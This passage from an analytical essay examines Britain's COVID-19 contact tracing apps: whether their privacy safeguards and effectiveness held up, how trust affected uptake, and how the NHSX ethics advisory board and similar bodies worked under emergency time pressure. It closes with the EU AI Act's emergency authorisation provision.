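One could therefore argue that the safeguards mostly held in Britain. The app was voluntary, outsiders could inspect it, and the version released nationwide collected very little data. *Answers in the App Store?* (Mevsimler, 2023), a briefing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, calls the UK one of the few countries with adequate regulation and oversight of such technologies. That seems generous for the early months, when ministers rejected the one bill written specifically for these apps.

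Apple and Google also deserve much of the credit, because their rules for developers required strong privacy protections. This was lucky for British users, but it meant that two companies not accountable to British voters had more influence over the design of a public health system than Parliament did. They also decided which phones could run it, excluding iPhones older than the 6S, a model from 2015.

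### Did the second app reduce infections?

The contact tracing app in England and Wales probably prevented many cases and deaths, though the exact number is very uncertain. Mevsimler describes a study by the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Oxford that used anonymised data from the app to estimate that it averted a million cases in its first year. Thompson credits the app with preventing 9,600 deaths. It cost £35 million, out of £13.5 billion for the whole test and trace service. On these figures, the app cost £35 per case averted and about £3,600 per death averted, which would be very cheap for a health measure. It would still be cheap if the true benefit were a tenth as large.

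Thompson also cites Turing research which estimated that for every 1% increase in app users, infections fell by 0.8% according to a model, or 2.3% according to a statistical analysis. Models of this type rely on assumptions about how many people get alerts and what they do next. Statistical analyses usually compare places with more and fewer users, which can overstate the app's effect because people who install it may also be more careful in other ways or find it easier to work from home.

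The app's privacy protections contributed to this uncertainty. The Turing and Oxford researchers acknowledged that they had only minimal, aggregated data, and Boiten had predicted in June 2020 that the new design would yield almost no research data. But some of the uncertainty was avoidable. Mevsimler notes that the government never commissioned an independent study, and that nobody has properly compared the app with alternatives such as spending more on human contact tracers.

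The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* on 19 November 2026. De Souza of the Association of Directors of Public Health, in *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7* (De Souza, 2026), agrees with the inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, that data collection and evaluation fell short across the pandemic response. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the inquiry also found that the apps had accessibility problems, particularly for digitally excluded groups, and that people who had to isolate got too little financial and practical help. That lack of help limits what any app could achieve, because someone who loses a week's wages by staying at home may well ignore the alert. The inquiry made nine recommendations and called for a single UK-wide system with reliable financial support.

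### Did trust bring in users?

The Cambridge argument depends on safeguards increasing trust and on trust increasing use. Thompson was convinced of the second step. His team ran a trial in Newham, a London borough where seven in ten residents are from ethnic minority communities, and found that the main barriers to downloading the app were not knowing about it, not knowing about or believing in its privacy protections, and not trusting the government. Mevsimler cites a survey consistent with this, in which Black, Asian and minority ethnic participants worried more about how the authorities would use their data, and concludes that they were less likely to use the technology.

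The evidence for the first step is much weaker. Thompson's team found that adoption around the world ranged from 3% in Italy, which had favoured the more private, decentralised design, to 24% in Australia, which had the centralised one. This is the opposite of what one would expect if privacy safeguards were the main driver of uptake, although two countries can't settle the matter and Italy's app may have had less time to spread. Support was also high on the Isle of Wight for an app that privacy experts were attacking.

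Even effective privacy safeguards may fail to reassure people, partly because most never learn which design their app uses. Mevsimler cites interviews in which people imagined that contact tracing apps could track their every move, although the British apps did not collect location data.

By 13 October 2020, people had downloaded the second app about 17.5 million times, equal to 36% of adults. This was well above Australia's figure, and Thompson partly credits privacy. But the app also had a large advertising campaign, free data from the phone companies and useful extra features, and he calls the venue check-in a key factor in its rapid adoption. It also launched in the autumn, months after most of the arguments about the first app. Nobody ran an experiment to separate these causes, such as showing some people a plain explanation of the privacy protections and comparing their downloads with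 everyone else's.

Download counts also overstate use, because millions of people installed the app and never activated it. One study found that people gave up on contact tracing apps because they lost confidence that the apps worked. Strong privacy protections don't address that kind of distrust, though evidence of effectiveness might.

Distrust clearly kept some people away, so weak safeguards were a risk. It is less clear that stronger safeguards attracted many users. Thompson's 36% of adults was also 46% of the adults with a suitable smartphone, which implies that about a fifth of adults could not have run the app, whatever its safeguards.

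## Can ethical review keep pace with an emergency?

Ethical review kept pace with Britain's first contact tracing app, as the reviewers finished their main advice before the Isle of Wight trial began. They had much more trouble getting the government to publish that advice and share the test results they asked for. Their work is the closest anyone has come to trying ethics with urgency in practice, because the government gave one group of outsiders a few weeks to advise on a single fast-moving project.

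### The app's ethics advisory board

In early April 2020, NHSX set up an Ethics Advisory Board for the app. Jonathan Montgomery, a professor of health care law at University College London, chaired it. Its unpaid members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, two members of the public and the head of the campaign group Privacy International. The board met 12 times between 2 April and 9 July, weekly for most of that period, according to its *Report on the work of the Ethics Advisory Group to NHSx* (2020).

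The board could advise on how to build the app, but not on whether to build one. People who think such apps are unfair in principle, because many people don't own a smartphone, could not have done the job. The terms of reference also let the project's steering committee act on the board's advice "at their discretion".

The members expected a launch within weeks, so they hurried. On 24 April, 22 days after their first meeting, Montgomery (2020), in *Key principles for an ethical and effective CV19 contact tracing app*, gave Health Secretary Matt Hancock the board's conditional support, along with six principles:

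1. Value: the app must bring enough benefit to users or society to justify its introduction and any harm to individuals.
2. Impact: there must be good reason to believe that it will help control the outbreak.
3. Security and privacy: it should collect as little data as possible and protect what it collects.
4. Accountability: there must be a clear process for making decisions about the app, with democratic accountability, especially when someone wants to add functions or collect more data.
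5. Transparency: the public must be able to inspect the code and find out what data the app gathers and why.
6. Control: using the app should be voluntary, and users should be able to see what kinds of data it holds about them and delete them.

An app team is unlikely to reject any of these, which limits how much they can settle. The letter's more specific advice was more useful. Because the app relied on self-reported symptoms, one user's report of an ordinary cough could send several strangers home for days. Montgomery accepted that this was faster than waiting for test results, but he warned that false alerts could undermine trust in the app and missed cases could give users a false sense of security. He also warned that the government should not go ahead without widespread testing.

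The public did not see this warning for almost three weeks. Hancock had to approve publication and did so on 13 May, according to *Providing ethics advice in a pandemic, in theory and in practice* (Wilson, Hume and colleagues, 2023). (James Wilson sat on the board.) By then everyone on the Isle of Wight had been able to install the app for six days. Digital Health reported that the government's reply, published the same week, did not address false positives or the need for testing.

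The delay also hurt NHSX. On 27 April, Digital Health's *NHSX sets up ethics advisory board to oversee contact-tracing app* (2020) quoted a privacy campaigner who called NHSX's lack of transparency "beyond an embarrassment". The board later concluded that, because outsiders could not see the discussions, critics had unfairly accused NHSX of missing ethical issues it was considering.

### What the board could see, and what it changed

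The board asked for the technical results of a test at a Royal Air Force base and of the Isle of Wight trial, but NHSX did not show it the data. The results mattered because iPhones would reportedly stop the app from working in the background. NHSX said it had found a solution but did not explain how it worked, and the board later came to believe that the problem had never been solved. When an MP asked whether the board would get unrestricted access to information, the government answered that it received "frequent, detailed briefings", according to Parallel Parliament. The briefings may well have been frequent and detailed and still have left out the test results.

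Even so, the members noticed things that a busy developer might miss. In the first app, each phone changed its code once a day, whereas Apple and Google's system changed it every 15 minutes. A daily code would let the authority check whether someone who was supposed to be isolating had been near lots of other phones. The board never learned whether NHSX had chosen daily codes for this reason. Rapid foresight is meant to spot such possibilities before launch, and here it took a few people who understood the design and had time to think.

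Samuel and Lucivero (2021), in *Bringing ethics into governance*, interviewed eight people who had worked on the app, advised on it or sat on the board. One said the developers had not seen self-reported symptoms as a problem until the board raised it, but then took it seriously. Another said the board had helped them decide what was acceptable when others wanted the app to collect location, age, ethnicity and medical conditions. A more critical interviewee thought the board members' only real power was to quit, and some members did threaten to. This evidence is thin because 18 of the 26 people invited did not take part, and some of those who did were judging their own work.

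In May the government formally committed itself to all six principles and promised to keep app data from the police unless a court ordered otherwise. The team behind the second app also used the principles, for example by making sure that people without the app could still leave their details at a venue. The second app also dropped alerts based on self-reported symptoms, but large-scale testing had started by then, so the government might well have made this change without any board.

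Accounts differ on how the board ended. Its report says its responsibilities came to their "logical conclusion" when the government halted the first app. Wilson and colleagues write that the government dissolved it in July, after leaks from its meetings and interviews in which members complained about the information they were getting. In August the Test and Trace team wrote that it was setting up an advisory group for its whole programme. But Wilson and colleagues found that neither the programme, for which the government set aside £37 billion, nor the new app had an independent ethics board.

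### A group that already existed

Britain also had a standing body, the Moral and Ethical Advisory Group, which first met in October 2019 to advise the government on matters including health emergencies. Montgomery co-chaired it, and his evidence to the public inquiry, *Witness Statement of Professor Sir Jonathan Montgomery* (2024), records 29 meetings on the pandemic. The first was on 10 March 2020, more than three weeks before the app board existed. Officials amended a draft ethical framework for social care in response to members' comments, and two meetings in April strongly influenced the guidance on visiting dying relatives and attending funerals.

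But the group could not agree on general principles. When Montgomery drafted some for discussion on 1 April, members disagreed about whether lotteries are a fair way to allocate treatment, whether children or older people should get extra weight, and whether someone with only one possible treatment has a stronger claim than someone more likely to benefit. He judged that reaching a consensus would have taken too long. This is a difficulty for fast ethics, because a team building software to rank patients needs answers to these questions.

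An earlier committee wrote an ethical framework for pandemic flu in 2007, and Scotland and Wales drew on its principles for the COVID-19 guidance they published on 3 and 12 April 2020. This supports Cave and colleagues' idea of doing the slow part of ethical review in advance. But officials also have to use the framework, and Wilson and colleagues found that the government in Westminster did not use it to explain its policies.

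The group's last topic, in December 2021, was AI in medical imaging. The government disbanded the group in October 2022 and planned to rely instead on existing resources, a directory of experts and an advisory group convened when needed. The next emergency may therefore begin with a hurried search for members, as the last one did.

### Questions, steps and committees

Review can also be quick without a board. *Ethical guidelines for COVID-19 tracing apps* (Morley, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) lists 16 questions for anyone building or judging a contact tracing app. Four are about whether it is the right app to develop, based on whether it is necessary, proportionate, likely to work and temporary. The other twelve are about whether the team is developing it in the right way, for example whether people can erase their data and whether there is a plan for shutting the app down. Each question has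 a better and a worse answer, and in theory an ethical app gets the better answer to all 16.

A team could work through the list in an afternoon if it had the evidence. Britain's first app would score well for being voluntary and open to inspection, and badly for storing data centrally and relying on self-reported symptoms. The second app would do better, but an app scores worse on one question if its developers can keep adding features, and extra features such as the venue check-in were part of the second app's appeal. Morley and colleagues accept that such trade-offs will arise and that the right answers depend on the country. They want an independent body to ask the questions again regularly.

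Leslie's five steps are broader. As El-Haddadeh, Fadlalla and Hindi (2021), in *Is There a Place for Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Pandemics?*, summarise them, researchers should:

- practise open science and share data responsibly
- think and act according to the methods of responsible research and innovation
- adopt ethical principles that give them a shared vocabulary for weighing conflicting values
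- build public trust through transparency, accountability and consent
- innovate equitably and protect the interests of the vulnerable.

The five steps are working habits more than a form of review. Many of the 2020 prediction models were based on tiny samples. Better data sharing would have helped, but hospitals need time to agree on how to share records, and building trust takes even longer. A team that starts on the steps during an outbreak will get only part of the benefit.

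Research ethics committees can stop a project, which the app board could not. In England, the Health Research Authority runs a system of these committees, which decide whether trials may go ahead. However, they normally judge a written plan, and the app kept changing. NHSX told the board at one briefing that the app would run on phones with Android 6 or iOS 10.3, then launched the pilot for Android 8 and iOS 13, which far fewer people had. Approval of the first plan would have meant little for the second, so a committee overseeing software like this would need to review it repeatedly.

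### Does advice without power do any good?

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies data and AI, concluded from the app that "oversight mechanisms need power to be effective". The board's experience mostly supports this. It could not make NHSX hand over test results or make Hancock publish a letter. Bethell (2020) said in *NHSX*, a written answer to Parliament, that even the board's minutes would be published only once the steering committee had agreed to them.

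There are good reasons not to give such a board a veto. Wilson and colleagues point out that ministers, unlike ethicists, answer to voters. Montgomery adds that officials need a group with which they can discuss half-formed policies in confidence, and he thinks it unrealistic to expect that group to be a public critic as well. But neither argument counts against giving the board a right to see test results or a fixed date for publishing its advice. A board with these two powers would have left every decision to ministers, who could still have ignored its advice but would have had to do so publicly.

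A fast process can also be a mere formality. A 2021 consultation on compulsory vaccination for health and care staff drew 34,929 responses containing 8.3 million words of free text. The government announced its decision 11 working days after it closed, and Wilson and colleagues suggest that the government may have acted in bad faith. The timing alone doesn't prove this, because seven or eight people working full time could have read every word in that period at 250 words a minute. It would be more useful to know whether any of the responses changed the policy.

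### Was the app needed at all?

In *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic*, Ishmaev, Dennis and van den Hoven (2021) argue that emergencies encourage people to pose false dilemmas, such as "health vs privacy" and "health vs economy", as if there were no other options. Decentralised apps are a good answer to the first. "Speed or ethics" looks like another false dilemma, and the Cambridge researchers also reject it.

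But Ishmaev and colleagues' argument also raises the question of whether anyone needs a tool, which comes before any review of it. They warn against treating speculative technology as a replacement for proven measures such as testing, protective equipment and manual contact tracing. In April 2020, the British government planned for the app to lead the recovery, before mass testing or manual tracing was in place. Wilson and colleagues write that for the app to work, nearly everyone with a suitable phone had to install it and keep using it for months, it had to detect other phones reliably, and most of those alerted had to stay at home.

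These requirements multiply. Suppose that 60% of people use the app, that it detects 80% of close encounters between users, and that 70% of those alerted isolate. Both people in an encounter need the app, so it covers only 36% of encounters (60% of 60%). Multiplying by the other two figures gives about 20%, so even with these fairly generous assumptions, four in five risky encounters would not lead to isolation. Such an app is worth having as a supplement, but a national strategy can't depend mainly on it.

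The board discussed the requirements at its first meetings, but its terms of reference did not allow it to tell the government that the whole strategy was flawed. This is a serious limitation, because a board that can't consider alternatives may only be able to make a bad plan slightly more ethical.

But some trade-offs are real. El-Haddadeh and colleagues compared Britain's app with Qatar's and concluded that Qatar's met fewer ethical requirements but did much more to control the virus. The comparison is weak because the two countries differ in many other ways and the evidence came from official documents, media reports and tweets. It also predates the Turing and Oxford estimate of how many cases the British app averted. Still, speed can matter morally in its own right. In March 2021, members of the Moral and Ethical Advisory Group noted that if vaccinating people in order of age was much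 faster than the alternatives, this alone might ease other concerns about fairness.

### Who bears the risk?

Moss and Metcalf (2020) argue in *High Tech, High Risk* that machine learning creates risks and moves them from some people to others, often towards those who are already worse off. They worry more about the effects of a tool that works than about the failures most ethical reviews look for. For example, a perfectly accurate alert is useful to an office worker who can stay at home on full pay, but a cleaner without sick pay who gets the same alert has to choose between losing wages and perhaps infecting other people.

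Moss and Metcalf also question which problems developers choose to solve. One proposed tool would detect low blood oxygen in emergency patients, but staff can often see this from a patient's pale skin or blue lips, so the tool might just add a step. They suggest that diagnosis attracts developers because it is what well-paid doctors do, while keeping nurses supplied with masks is duller and less lucrative.

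A supporter of ethics with urgency can accept nearly all of this. The app board asked for an assessment of the effects on disadvantaged groups, and a short foresight exercise could easily include the question of who would lose income because of an alert. Acting on the answer is harder, because app developers can't introduce sick pay. Reviewers need to reach the people who can, who in Britain were ministers.

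### Keeping mistakes reversible

Rapid foresight depends on predicting harms reasonably well, and in the spring of 2020 people often couldn't. *Applying a Precautionary Approach to Mobile Contact Tracing for COVID-19* (Nijsingh, van Bergen and Wild, 2020) describes how the uncertainties about contact-tracing apps compounded each other. If an app works badly, fewer people use it, which makes it work worse. Collecting more data might improve it but could also put people off, and making it compulsory might reduce public support. Nobody knew how large any of these effects would be.

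They advise keeping options open. A measure that would be impossible, very costly or disruptive to undo needs a strong justification, although better evidence can later support a less reversible choice. They recommend setting an end date for any surveillance and running local trials before a national launch. They also prefer a keychain or card to a phone app, because people can simply throw a physical object away.

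This advice is useful alongside foresight, because it is often easier to tell whether a decision can be undone than to predict its effects. It would have favoured the Isle of Wight trial and counted against a central database from which users could not delete their records. Its main weakness is that waiting can also do irreversible harm, because people can die while a health service runs a careful local trial. Nijsingh and colleagues say that too much hesitation could make the crisis worse. Reversibility therefore helps most when choosing between tools that seem about equally likely to work.

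### The emergency exception in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, builds some reversibility into law. It normally requires a conformity assessment, a check that a system meets the Act's requirements, before anyone sells or uses an AI system that the Act classes as high-risk. Under Article 46, a national market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on sale, can authorise a specific system in its own country before the assessment is complete. It can do so only for exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets.

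The authorisation lasts for a limited period, during which the developer must complete the assessment without undue delay. The authority must also conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, so the exception, unlike the FDA's emergency route, shortens the procedure without lowering the standard. The authority then informs the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If the Commission finds the authorisation unjustified, the authority must withdraw it.

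In urgent cases, such as an imminent threat to people's lives, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system and request authorisation during or after its use. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and discard all the results. For AI in medical devices, the exceptions in medical device law apply instead, so Article 46 would not have covered most of the diagnostic tools of 2020. Discarding results also can't undo actions already taken because of them, such as sending an ambulance to the wrong patient.
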